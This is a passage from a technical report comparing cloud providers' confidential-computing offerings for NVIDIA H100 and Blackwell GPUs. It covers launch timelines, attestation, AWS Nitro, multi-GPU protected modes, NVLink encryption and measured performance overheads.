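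The confidential version of the smaller size also lacked accelerated networking, which gives the ordinary version a more direct path to the network card. Microsoft's *NCCads_H100_v5 sizes series* listed the feature as unsupported in November 2024. Neither version supports live migration.

### What the preview customers tried

Hande described four uses that customers had tested during Azure's preview. Customers transcribed speech with Whisper, searched video for unusual behaviour, and used Stable Diffusion on confidential car designs. A financial institution and its subsidiaries also analysed billions of transactions together in a "clean room", where parties can combine their data without showing it to one another.

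OpenAI was among the testers, and its head of security, Matthew Knight, said the company had worked with Azure to "validate and test" its Whisper model on the confidential GPUs. The largest version of Whisper has about 1.5 billion weights and uses about 3 gigabytes, a thirtieth of the GPU's memory. The test therefore showed that OpenAI could run one of its own models this way, but didn't show whether it could run its large language models.

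Edgeless Systems, a German security company, did some of the most substantial work. It added GPU support to Constellation, its version of Kubernetes for confidential computing, and built Continuum AI, a service that keeps users' requests to a language model secret. Su put this service first among the preview's uses in the NVIDIA post *Now in General Availability*.

Other customers mostly described plans. Cyborg, which makes encrypted search software, was waiting for general availability before launching its own product, and the Royal Bank of Canada looked forward to adding the machines to its clean room. These comments show demand, but Microsoft chose them for a product launch, and none of the customers quoted mentioned a fault or gave a measured speed.

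Microsoft published its own speed tests. Hande reported that confidential mode caused negligible delays for most of the language models tested, but longer delays for small models. The tests used a 550-series driver newer than NVIDIA's first production release, so Azure had already adopted at least one update.

Encrypting and submitting each piece of work takes a fixed amount of time, which slows small models proportionally more. If it took half a millisecond per step, for example, it would slow a model that needs 5 milliseconds per step by 10 per cent, but one that needs 50 milliseconds by only 1 per cent. Hande therefore advised customers to process more requests together or use longer inputs, so that the GPU does more calculation for each submission. The tests also compared results with and without CUDA graphs, which submit a series of GPU operations at once.

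For Google's launch, Young and Lugani's *From clicks to clusters* quoted three customers, Super Protocol, Anjuna Security and Modelyo, all of which build services on confidential computing. Anjuna said it had helped Google validate the machines and could now run its confidential containers on them. Like Azure's customers, the three companies gave no measurements.

### Regions, quotas and ways to buy

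Azure launched in two regions, East US 2 in Virginia and West Europe in the Netherlands. Canonical wrote a week later that Microsoft planned to add more. Two years later, Microsoft had added Central US and South Central US, for a total of four, according to Cloud Mercato's price listings.

In November 2026 CloudPrice listed a Linux machine in East US 2 at $6.98 an hour, or about $5,095 for a month of continuous use. The price was $7.89 in the two newer US regions and $8.90 in a fourth region, whose name CloudPrice shows only to subscribers. The fourth region is almost certainly West Europe, because CloudPrice's Windows price there, $10.74, is the same as Cloud Mercato's price for West Europe.

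Microsoft limits the number of processor cores each customer may use, and customers who need more must file a support request. In its March 2026 instructions, Microsoft warned that even an approved quota does not guarantee that a machine will be available. Customers also couldn't resize their H100 confidential machines, and they had to arrange their own backup in case one failed.

Google launched in three zones, one each in the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio. A zone is one or more data centres within a region. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* still listed only those three in September 2026. A customer who must keep data in one region therefore has no second zone there to fall back on.

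Google offers TDX and H100s separately in many regions. It expanded TDX machines without GPUs from three regions to ten, and the directory page *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-1g* lists the ordinary version of the H100 machine in 16. Google may have too few A3 servers with TDX enabled, or may see too little demand for them, but the location lists don't show which.

The larger difference from Azure is in how customers can buy the machine. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* gave only two options as of October 2026:

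- **Spot.** The customer uses spare capacity at a discount, and Google can take the machine back at short notice.

- **Flex-start.** The customer asks for a machine and waits until one is free. It can then run for between ten minutes and seven days, after which Google deletes it.

Google doesn't offer the confidential H100 machine on demand or let customers reserve one in advance. Confidential mode is probably not the main reason, because Google offered the ordinary one-GPU machine in the same two ways as the confidential one when *Announcing smaller machine types for A3 High VMs* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2025) introduced it in January 2025. However, the ban on reservations applies to all of Google's TDX machines.

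These terms suit a training run or an overnight batch of documents, which can resume from a saved copy. They are awkward for a service that has to answer users at any hour, because each replacement machine has to pass attestation and reload the model's weights, and one may not be available when the old machine stops. Google supports the product for production, so July 2025 is the correct date for its general availability. But Azure's product is more usable for a customer who needs a machine for months.

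The two companies also price the protection differently. Bhatia wrote in 2023 that Azure's confidential virtual machines came "with no extra cost". Google adds a charge for each virtual processor and each gigabyte of memory, as Young and Lugani explained in October 2024.

Both clouds have continued to support few guest operating systems. Canonical offered Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 when Azure's machine became generally available, but Microsoft's own instructions listed only 22.04 in March 2026. For its H100 machine, Google recommends Ubuntu 22.04 or version 113 of Container-Optimized OS, its small version of Linux for running containers. Other systems may start under TDX, but Google does not officially support them with the GPU.

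Google's customers have to prepare the guest virtual machine themselves. They install NVIDIA's driver and turn on the Linux encryption functions that the driver uses to protect its link to the GPU. They then set the driver to stay loaded and restart the machine. Huang's announcement wrongly gives the processor technology as AMD's SEV-SNP. The machine uses TDX, so a key server set up to accept only AMD's reports would reject its attestation evidence.

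### Kubernetes and Confidential Space

Many companies run AI services with Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across machines called nodes and restarts programs that fail. Google's version is Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE). The customer manages the nodes in GKE's Standard mode, and Google manages them in Autopilot mode.

Google improved its confidential H100 nodes quickly between preview and launch. A July 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* listed support for Standard mode only and required customers to install the GPU driver by hand. When Young and Lugani announced general availability, Google supported both GKE modes. Google Cloud can now install the driver automatically on nodes running GKE version 1.33.3 or later.

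Each node still has only one H100, and customers can't divide it between programs with Multi-Instance GPU, a use NVIDIA described in 2022. Google also doesn't support joining several of these machines for a single job, so a company could run twenty copies of a small model on twenty nodes to serve more users but couldn't spread one large model across them.

Google did not finish the H100 version of Confidential Space until April 2026. Hospitals that wanted to train a model together without showing one another their records therefore had to wait nine months past the headline date for a finished product.

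Microsoft also offered confidential containers, but at first only on CPUs. The company wrote in *How Azure is ensuring the future of GPUs is confidential*, published after the 2023 conference, that it expected to extend them to GPUs "over time". In the meantime, Edgeless Systems' work on Constellation let Azure's preview customers use Kubernetes.

### Why Google finished ten months later

Neither company has publicly explained why Google launched ten months after Azure, but the preview dates narrow down the possible causes. Azure took ten months to go from opening sign-ups to general availability, and Google took about as long, nine or ten months from its first private preview. Google finished later because it started about eleven months later.

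The processor in Google's A3 machines is the best-documented part of the explanation. The machines already had fourth-generation Intel Xeon processors when Google introduced them in May 2023, as Neowin's *A3 VMs now in private preview on Google Cloud* reported. A machine's processor determines which confidential technology it can use, as Young and Lugani (2024) explained in *How Confidential Accelerators can boost AI workload security*, so the A3 had to use TDX.

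Google made TDX generally available on its ordinary C3 machines on 27 September 2024, three days after Azure's H100 launch, and began its private H100 preview in October. A plausible inference is that the preview had to wait for TDX, since Google would have had little reason to invite customers to test a GPU on a CVM technology that it did not yet support for production.

Azure released its Genoa CVMs in the opposite order. Microsoft started selling the GPU version in September 2024 and began to preview the version without GPUs only in November. But it had already been selling SEV-SNP machines on older AMD processors for more than two years, so it was adapting a familiar technology to a new processor, whereas Google was still finishing its first TDX product.

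Google would probably not have saved much time by using AMD processors. Its AMD SEV-SNP machines became generally available in June 2024, only three months before its Intel TDX machines, and it would have needed a new H100 server design. Google's late start with both technologies seems to have delayed it more than its choice between them.

Control of the hypervisor explains little of the gap, because Microsoft and Google each maintain their own and could add GPU passthrough without waiting for an official Linux or QEMU release.

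Microsoft had more experience with confidential GPUs. Its earlier preview with NVIDIA's A100 gave customers up to four GPUs in a virtual machine with secure boot and a virtual TPM, though with weaker protection than the H100's. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had worked with NVIDIA on the technology "for several years". This joint work very likely helped Azure start testing early, but neither company has said how much time it saved.

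In April and June 2024, Google described A3 machines with Protected PCIe, the mode in which one CVM gets all eight GPUs. At that time, NVIDIA's production software supported only one GPU per CVM, and the A3 came only with eight. Google announced A3 sizes with one, two and four GPUs on 24 January 2025, and it launched the confidential product on the one-GPU size. Azure's ordinary NC H100 v5 series already had a one-GPU size.

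Google could hardly have opened a public preview of a3-highgpu-1g before introducing the machine type, so the wait for it probably accounts for some of the time between October 2024 and April 2025. That wait does not explain why the private preview began so late, since Google could have tested an unreleased size with invited customers. Google has also not said why it launched without Protected PCIe.

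NVIDIA's list of supported systems may also have caused some delay, but the evidence for this is the weakest. In April 2024 the only Intel processor on the list was Emerald Rapids, while Google's A3 machines use the older Sapphire Rapids. Google also needed to let several customers share an eight-GPU server, with one GPU each, or most of the GPUs would have stood idle. NVIDIA listed that arrangement as supported in August 2025, just after Google's launch. But Google may well have received the software earlier, and Azure had by then been selling one-GPU machines for almost a year.

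## AWS and other providers, 2023 to 2026

AWS opened its ordinary H100 machines in July 2023, slightly earlier than Azure and Google Cloud, but it has apparently never offered the GPU's confidential mode. As of June 2026, AWS's list of confidential computing features covered its own server design, its attestation tools and memory encryption on the main processor, but not NVIDIA's mode. When AWS opened its newest NVIDIA machines on 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Garman, still gave "enhanced security through Nitro", AWS's own system, as a reason to run NVIDIA GPUs there (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

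Jang writes that AWS customers can combine Nitro with NVIDIA's confidential mode, but doesn't name an AWS product that allows it. Only the host can switch the mode on, so someone renting a virtual machine would need AWS to do it.

NVIDIA's first production software supported only one GPU per CVM, which was a practical obstacle for AWS because it had no machine with a single H100 until 12 August 2025 (*Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available*, 2025). That doesn't explain the delay since then. AWS probably sees little need for NVIDIA's mode, because it describes its own confidential computing as "always on".

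### How Nitro works

AWS defines confidential computing as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to protect customers' code and data from outside access during processing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition also requires attestation. A CVM protects its memory by blocking the hypervisor's access to it, whereas AWS keeps the hypervisor in control and tries to prevent anyone from using it to reach a customer's data.

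AWS launched Nitro in 2017. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes its three main parts:

- **Nitro Cards** handle storage and networking on separate hardware, away from the main processor.

- **The Nitro Security Chip** guards the server's firmware against unauthorised changes.

- **The Nitro Hypervisor** is a small program with no remote login and no command line, so an administrator can't open a session on the server and look around.

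AWS staff maintain the servers through a fixed set of commands. According to AWS's security documentation, the system checks who gives each command and logs it, and none of the commands can return customer data. AWS has also written the restrictions into its service terms. In April 2024 the company said the protection covered its GPU machines, including the H100-based P5, and its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia (AWSInsider, 2024).

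AWS encrypts the main memory of its newer servers, but its list of features doesn't include encryption between the processor and an NVIDIA GPU. When the H100's confidential mode is off, data crosses the PCI Express link between them unencrypted. AWS's Nitro system protects this data by keeping people and other software off the server, but that wouldn't stop someone with physical access who could tap the link.

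Jang notes that Trainium and Inferentia don't encrypt their on-chip memory, but neither does the H100, which protects its memory with a firewall in confidential mode.

### Attestation on AWS

For years AWS's strongest attestation feature was Nitro Enclaves, isolated areas within a virtual machine that worked only on the CPU. In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for whole virtual machines (AWS, 2025). At the company's conference that year, Arvind and William Yap said the new feature brought enclave-like features to GPU and AI accelerator machines (*AWS re:Invent 2025*, transcript). By then, Azure had been selling attested H100 machines for a year.

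To keep a model's weights secret on AWS, the customer builds a machine image, calculates a measurement of its contents, and tells AWS's key service to decrypt the weights' key only for a machine with that measurement. A security module called NitroTPM records what the machine loads as it starts, and the Nitro Hypervisor signs the resulting measurement. The key service compares the two measurements and releases the key if they match.

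This lets a customer confirm that the right operating system, drivers and programs are running, but it provides much less information about the layers below. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two registers that would normally record the first boot code hold constant values so that AWS can update that code without breaking customers' checks. A customer therefore can't tell from those registers whether AWS has changed the code. AWS also doesn't describe a GPU-signed report like the one NVIDIA's confidential mode provides.

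### Whether Nitro is enough

A developer might reasonably prefer Nitro. Most customers worry about a curious or bribed employee, or an intruder with a stolen administrator password, and neither has an obvious route to the weights on a Nitro server. Customers don't have to change their programs or send data through a bounce buffer. Nitro also protects Trainium and eight-GPU machines, so a company that uses several kinds of chip can protect them all the same way.

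Users of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode must still trust NVIDIA's closed firmware and AMD's or Intel's processors, which have needed repeated security fixes. Wilson, an AWS vice president, says that confidential computing in general "fundamentally requires trust".

But Nitro requires a different kind of trust, because AWS operates the server, designs its security hardware, writes its hypervisor and signs the attestation. If a government secretly ordered AWS to copy a customer's model, AWS could in principle sign a hypervisor that reads the machine's memory, and that hypervisor would sign the customer's attestation evidence. AWS would also control the key service if the customer used the one AWS provides.

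If a cloud received the same order for an H100 in confidential mode, the CVM's memory would be encrypted with keys its hypervisor doesn't have. To read that memory, the cloud would need a security flaw, a physical attack or help from a chip maker. The separation isn't perfect, since the cloud may supply the firmware inside the CVM, as Google does. But the processor measures that firmware, so a customer would at least see that it had changed.

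Nitro may well be sufficient protection against individual employees. NVIDIA's mode gives a developer more protection than Nitro does against the cloud company itself, or against a state that can compel it. AWS offers AMD's SEV-SNP on some machines, but that covers the main processor, not the GPU.

### What outside reviewers checked

AWS hired the security company NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro. The reviewers examined seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of the report, concluded that the design fully supported all seven. It noted, for instance, that administrators' access tokens expire quickly and that quotas limit how many servers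 one person could affect.

Redford and Kuan's review confirmed only the system's design, although Liguori presented it as confirmation of AWS's claims in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. They relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents, and did no practical testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, firmware, Nitro Cards or physical security, and they couldn't guarantee that AWS had built the system as described. They finished in April 2023, three months before AWS made its H100 machines available, and none of the seven claims concerns GPUs.

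In 2026 AWS introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of its hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart, along with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof. The proof is much stronger evidence than interviews can give. Wilson says it covers memory errors, mistakes in the isolation logic and unauthorised flows of information between virtual machines.

Saidi, another AWS vice president, says the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Inspection would help establish whether the code is sound, but customers would still depend on AWS to run the inspected version on their server.

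### Oracle and Alibaba Cloud

Oracle sells ordinary H100s and confidential virtual machines, but apparently no confidential virtual machines with H100s. As of October 2026, Oracle's *Confidential Computing* listed only machines with AMD processors and no GPUs. On the newer machines, which use SEV-SNP, customers can set up their own attestation service. Oracle's H100s come in whole physical servers, each with eight GPUs and fourth-generation Intel Xeon processors, according to Data Center Dynamics.

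Alibaba Cloud rents GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential mode. Its gn8v-tee machine family uses Intel TDX and comes with one or eight GPUs, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*. The eight-GPU version uses Protected PCIe, which leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. It has 768 gigabytes of GPU memory in total, about eight times as much as Azure's confidential H100 machine.

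Alibaba Cloud doesn't name the GPU, but the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth match the H20, a Hopper GPU that NVIDIA made for China under American export rules. NVIDIA listed the H20 among the GPUs supported in confidential mode in August 2025, so it is the most likely candidate.

The launch date is also uncertain. Alibaba Cloud's *Release notes for ECS features* date the first TDX instructions to February 2024 and the ordinary gn8v family to 20 November 2024, but give no separate date for the confidential version. Alibaba had published instructions for the confidential version by March 2026. They direct customers to a single zone in Beijing, while the product description mentions other regions, including some outside mainland China, and tells customers to go through a sales representative.

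| Provider | Hopper GPUs | Processor technology | NVIDIA's confidential mode | Customer attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, P5 | One or eight H100s | Nitro | Apparently never offered | Machine image, signed by AWS, from September 2025 |
| Oracle, whole servers | Eight H100s | Fourth-generation Xeon; TDX support unclear | No packaged product | Renter would have to set it up |
| Alibaba Cloud, gn8v-tee | One or eight, probably H20s | TDX | Yes, by March 2026 | CPU and GPU |

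Alibaba's customers can run NVIDIA's local verifier to check the GPUs. On the larger machine, a similar tool checks all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Alibaba Cloud's *Build measured LLM inference environment on a heterogeneous confidential computing instance* describes a setup for the language model DeepSeek-R1 in which people can also check the CVM before they send questions to the model on the machine.

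Two details weaken Alibaba's attestation check. Customers download the verifier from Alibaba and, in the example, ask Alibaba's service whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. That request omits the nonce that would normally rule out an old answer. Alibaba's start-up script marks the GPU as ready for work as soon as the driver loads, before the customer has attested it.

Customers may also have to enlarge the bounce buffer. By default it has at most one gibibyte of memory, which the disks and network cards also use. An eight-GPU machine with extra disks or network cards can run out of this memory and fail to start. Alibaba tells customers to start with the basic configuration and enlarge the buffer to eight gibibytes before adding anything.

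### Renting a whole server

A customer who rents a whole physical server (bare metal) can control the host operating system, the hypervisor and sometimes the BIOS settings, so they don't need the provider to switch on confidential mode. With a suitable processor, they could try the mode when NVIDIA released its trial software in July 2023 and build a production system from February 2024, seven months before Azure's product was ready.

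Not every H100 server was suitable. For example, only some models of Intel's fourth-generation Xeon supported TDX, so a customer renting a server from Oracle would first have had to find out which model it used. Customers of smaller providers such as CoreWeave and Cirrascale would also have needed the right processor and enough control over the host.

Nertney's 2023 white paper divides the set-up into seven steps, the first four of which prepare the host and the GPU. Azure and Google do that part for their customers. A guide by Oracle for the newer B200 GPU shows what a renter has to do instead:

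1. Turn on TDX in the server's BIOS.

2. Install a suitable host kernel and QEMU, change the kernel's start-up settings, restart the server and check that TDX is working.

3. Unload NVIDIA's driver from the host, because the tool that changes the mode can't work while a driver is using the GPU. Then switch on confidential mode and reset the GPU. The setting survives later restarts and power cuts.

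4. Assign the GPU to Linux's passthrough driver and start a CVM with the GPU attached.

5. Install another suitable kernel inside the CVM, along with NVIDIA's driver, CUDA and the program that keeps the driver loaded.

The reader then confirms that confidential mode is on and manually marks the GPU as ready. The guide does not include GPU attestation, so anyone protecting real weights has to add that step. Its kernel and QEMU packages are previews not meant for production, as was Ubuntu's 2025 release for the H100 with TDX.

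Commercial software doesn't necessarily remove this work. enclaive, which sells confidential computing software, tells server operators to update the BIOS, GPU firmware and remote-management firmware, and to turn on the processor's protection. Its documentation gives driver version 535 as a typical minimum, although a production system with the H100 needs version 550 or later.

The renter also takes over the maintenance that a cloud provider would normally do, including security fixes for the host kernel and firmware updates for the processor and GPU. After each update, somebody has to check that attestation still works.

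NVIDIA's first production release supported only a single confidential GPU, so using a whole server to get one was expensive. Even in 2026, NVIDIA's design for confidential containers requires every GPU on the server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. That suits a company with one large model, but not a company that wants to divide the server among several customers.

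A company that runs a model for other people has the most to gain from this route. With the mode on and attestation working, it can give its users evidence that neither the data centre's staff nor its own host administrators can read their questions. It can do this without owning or managing the server. Edgeless Systems, for example, built its Continuum AI service on Azure's preview machines, where Microsoft managed the host.

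## From one GPU to eight, 2024 to 2026

A company that puts its model on a whole rented server often does so because the model is too large for one GPU. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, has 397 billion weights. In its compressed version each weight takes one byte, so the weights fill 397 gigabytes. An H100 in confidential mode can protect about 72 of its 80 gigabytes of memory, and

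397 ÷ 72 ≈ 5.5

so the weights alone need six H100s. Eight of them provide about 576 gigabytes, which leaves roughly 180 for the text the model is processing. At two bytes per weight the model takes 794 gigabytes and doesn't fit on eight H100s at all.

NVIDIA's first production software for the H100's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per CVM. The company added an eight-GPU mode in April 2025, but it did not encrypt traffic between the GPUs. Encrypting that traffic required the next generation of chips, Blackwell, and a driver that NVIDIA released around the end of 2025.

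### Why the one-GPU mode could not simply be repeated

GPUs that share a model exchange data constantly. In tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model, each GPU holds a slice of every layer. If a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, eight GPUs can each take one part of both:

y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₈x₈

Each GPU can compute its own term alone, but the next layer needs the whole sum, so the GPUs must first combine their results in an operation called an all-reduce.

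Splitting a model across GPUs creates a lot of traffic between them. The largest version of Llama 2 has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers between them for each token (a word or part of a word). With two bytes per number and two all-reduces per layer, that is 8,192 × 2 × 2 × 80 bytes, or about 2.6 megabytes per token, and about 10.5 gigabytes for a prompt of 4,000 tokens. NVLink on an H100 carries up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction and could move that in about 0.02 seconds. At the 4 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA measured through the bounce buffer, it would take 2.6 seconds. Real all-reduces move somewhat more data than this count includes.

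Sending everything through the CVM would therefore be safe but very slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) nonetheless says a secure system with several H100s must do this, because NVLink traffic on that generation is unprotected. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can reach the NVLinks, or the NVSwitch chips that route traffic between them, could read or alter the data.

Software could have encrypted the NVLink traffic on the H100. Gu and colleagues note that other GPUs can reach a small part of each GPU's memory that stays outside the firewall. One GPU could put encrypted data there for another to fetch and decrypt, but every all-reduce would then need extra copying and encryption.

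NVIDIA may have tried something like this. Its April 2025 announcement listed "NV Link encryption removed" among the changes and gave better performance as the reason. A user on its developer forum also referred to "huge overheads" from NVLink encryption on Hopper, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* NVIDIA has published no measurements of such a version.

### Protected PCIe

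NVIDIA's solution for Hopper was Protected PCIe (PPCIe), which it released for early access in June 2024 with the TRD3 version of its 550 driver. The host assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches in a server to one CVM. Data still passes encrypted between the CVM and each GPU through the bounce buffer, but the GPUs exchange data with one another unencrypted.

The mode relies on preventing anyone else from accessing the switches. No other customer has a GPU in the same group. The customer's attestation check covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so a switch with the wrong firmware or settings should fail the check before the customer releases any keys.

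NVIDIA announced general availability with CUDA 12.8 and the r570 driver on 23 April 2025, according to its blog index. That was ten months after early access and almost exactly a year after the corresponding announcement for a single H100. As with the single-GPU release, the technical documents came before the announcement. Nertney had added instructions for several GPUs to the deployment guide on 25 February.

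Host software may have contributed to the wait. For AMD servers, NVIDIA's announcement specified Ubuntu 25.04, which Canonical had released that month. Intel servers still needed a patched version of Ubuntu 24.04. The announcement also left out Intel's Sapphire Rapids, the processor in Google's H100 servers.

Owners of suitable servers faced further restrictions, which NVIDIA set out in its August 2025 release notes:

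- **All eight GPUs or none.** The mode works only on air-cooled servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four switches. A customer whose model needs three GPUs has to take all eight, and a cloud can't divide the server between customers.

- **One communication library.** Programs have to use NCCL, NVIDIA's standard library for exchanging data between GPUs. Most large-model software already does, but programs with their own methods may fail.

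- **No multicast.** This feature lets a GPU send the same data to several others at once through the switches, which speeds up some all-reduces.

- **No key rotation.** Customers still have to restart the CVM to get new keys.

- **No profiling tools.** Developers have to look for slow code with the mode off.

PPCIe does not protect against an attacker who can physically tap the connections between the GPUs. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" among NVIDIA's goals, and give devices that read PCI Express traffic as an example. Engineers commonly use such devices to test new hardware. Tapping NVLink is probably much harder, because its traffic runs between chips on a dense circuit board at very high speed, but PPCIe does not encrypt that traffic.

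Such an attacker would mostly see intermediate results rather than the weights, which normally travel over the encrypted PCI Express link when the model loads. Those results come from users' text and may reveal much of it, and they might also help someone reconstruct parts of the model. This is a small weakness for a company worried about its cloud provider's administrators, but a developer trying to keep weights from an intelligence service with access to the building would have more reason to wait for Blackwell.

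### Blackwell's encrypted NVLink

Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic. An NVIDIA representative wrote on the forum that the circuits work at "(near) line speeds", so performance would not degrade. As with the H100, NVIDIA built the feature into the chip before finishing the software.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release, with the r580 driver, made confidential mode generally available on the B200, the main Blackwell GPU for data centres. The release supported only one GPU per CVM, a limit the company called temporary. In a white paper from the same month, however, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that NVIDIA "currently supports" several GPUs with Blackwell, and described up to eight in one CVM with encrypted NVLink. A buyer who read the white paper without the release notes would have expected a feature the software did not yet provide.

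At least one customer started a CVM with eight GPUs before NVIDIA supported this, and reported on NVIDIA's forum that NVLink did not appear. NVIDIA replied that support would come in "an upcoming release". The customer later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption.

Those posts are undated, but NVIDIA's guides narrow down the release date. The November 2025 operations guide still covered only the single-GPU mode and PPCIe. Nertney updated the deployment guide for Blackwell on 7 January 2026. NVIDIA therefore probably released eight-GPU support around the turn of the year, although the deployment guide's history doesn't show whether the January update covered multiple GPUs.

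| Milestone | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, vendor GA | February to April 2024 | August 2025 |
| Eight GPUs, early access | June 2024 | None found |
| Eight GPUs, production software | 23 April 2025 | 590 driver, probably December 2025 or January 2026 |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer |

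NVIDIA took about a year to go from one GPU to eight with Hopper, and probably four or five months with Blackwell. Blackwell's NVLink encryption circuits very likely helped, because NVIDIA did not have to choose between encrypting NVLink traffic slowly and leaving it unencrypted. NVIDIA had also already adapted its driver, attestation tools and instructions for several GPUs.

Encrypted NVLink also makes it possible to divide a server's GPUs among several CVMs. Yin and Wang (2026), who work for Phala Network, a company that offers confidential computing services, tested this in *The Serialized Bridge* on eight B300s, an improved version of the B200. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, the host program that configures the switches, let them divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two CVMs at once, each with two GPUs, and each CVM could detect only its own pair. Data moved between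 the two GPUs in a CVM at 510 gigabytes per second.

With NVLink turned off, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network connection that carried about 10 megabytes per second, roughly 50,000 times less than NVLink. Yin and Wang did not compare encrypted with unencrypted NVLink, and a software fault kept them from testing calculations on all eight GPUs.

They also found a gap in attestation. A customer can check the CVM, the GPUs and the state of the NVLink connections, but gets no signed evidence of which Fabric Manager the host is running or how it has configured the switches. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but customers who share a server still have to trust the operator's software to some extent, unlike a customer with a single GPU.

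NVIDIA's sources are less clear about whether Blackwell's main memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it is, unlike the H100's, but Yin and Wang describe a firewall without encryption, as on the H100. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are separate from the GPU. The firewall seems more likely on the B200 and B300, whose memory is in the same package as the GPU.

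### A reference design for confidential containers

With eight GPUs working, NVIDIA turned to the software companies use to run AI services. On 23 March 2026 it described a reference design for confidential containers, a tested combination of hardware and software that others can copy. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and containers on an ordinary server share the host's kernel. In NVIDIA's design, the open-source program Kata Containers puts each Kubernetes pod, a small group of containers, into its own CVM. The CVM downloads and unpacks the containers itself, so the host never has access to their contents.

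NVIDIA reports that the design's first general release, version 1.0.0, supported one or several B200s, as well as Hopper GPUs with PPCIe. Version 1.1.0 added support for one or several B300s, according to NVIDIA's release notes. A CVM with several GPUs has to take every GPU on the server, so customers can't use the smaller groups that Yin and Wang tested. Programs in different containers also have to encrypt their own network traffic.

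NVIDIA has published a companion design for developers who want to keep their weights secret while running a model on a customer's premises. NVIDIA contrasts it with the two usual arrangements, in which either the customer sends data to a model the developer hosts or the developer releases the weights for the customer to download. In this design, the encrypted weights go to the customer's server, and a key service releases the key only after attestation. The customer decides what goes into the model, where the answers go and which records the system keeps.

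### TDISP and IDE

Blackwell's eight-GPU mode still sends data between the processor and the GPUs through bounce buffers. Two standards, TDISP and IDE, can make these buffers unnecessary.

IDE encrypts the PCI Express link with circuits at both ends. TDISP lets a CVM accept a device as part of its protected area. In outline, they work together as follows:

1. Trusted firmware from the processor's maker authenticates the GPU and sets up the keys for the link. The circuits at both ends then encrypt everything they send.

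2. The GPU locks its security settings. If the host tries to change them afterwards, the GPU leaves its trusted state.

3. The CVM checks the GPU's identity and settings, and accepts or rejects it.

4. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the processor lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly.

The data no longer needs a separate encrypted copy in shared memory, and processor cores no longer have to do the encryption. The operator can't read the data on the link, and the processor still blocks devices that the CVM has not accepted.

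The GPU, the processor and any PCI Express switch between them all have to support the standards. The H100 does not support them. NVIDIA calls Blackwell the first GPU that does, and it calls this support TEE-I/O. The processor equivalents are Intel's TDX Connect, designed for its Xeon 6 generation, and AMD's SEV-TIO, which began with Turin.

The software was still incomplete in 2026. Linux 6.19, released early that year, added a common framework for authenticating devices and encrypting the link, with AMD's SEV-TIO as its first user. The framework did not yet cover the later steps, in which a guest accepts a device and lets it use private memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur had described the direct method in August 2025 as something for "the future", and NVIDIA's release notes that month listed only bounce buffers for Blackwell.

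A year later, that had apparently not changed for customers. Khan, Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai tested a server with B200s and Xeon 6 processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which they posted on 27 August 2026, said TDISP depended on hardware and driver support "not yet shipping on this stack". Yin and Wang also treated TDISP as future work.

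Customers with very large jobs have the most to gain from TDISP support in both the GPU and the network card. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data moving between GPUs in different servers has to pass through bounce buffers and both processors. With TDISP, the GPU and the network card could exchange data directly within the protected area. Until both support it, NVLink encryption helps only among the GPUs that NVLink connects, which is eight on these servers.

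### How much speed Blackwell loses

Khan and colleagues found that confidential mode slowed well-configured models by 1 to 3 per cent, but they also measured losses of more than a third on the same kind of GPU. Yin and Wang reported losses of 13 to 27 per cent on the B300. The results for well-configured models seem to confirm NVIDIA's July 2026 statement that confidential mode reaches up to 98 per cent of normal speed.

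| Test | GPUs | Serving software | Loss of output speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | One B200 | Standard | 34 to 39% |
| Khan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | Patched | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Khan and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s | Patched | 1.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | Patched | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang, several models | One B300 | Standard | 13 to 27% |
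| NVIDIA, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | B300 server | Patched | 1.0 to 7.5% |

Khan and colleagues ran each test with confidential computing on and off, using the same server, disks and GPUs. Calculations on the GPU itself took almost exactly as long in both cases. The slowdown came from communication, and most of the difference between the results came from the software that serves the model.

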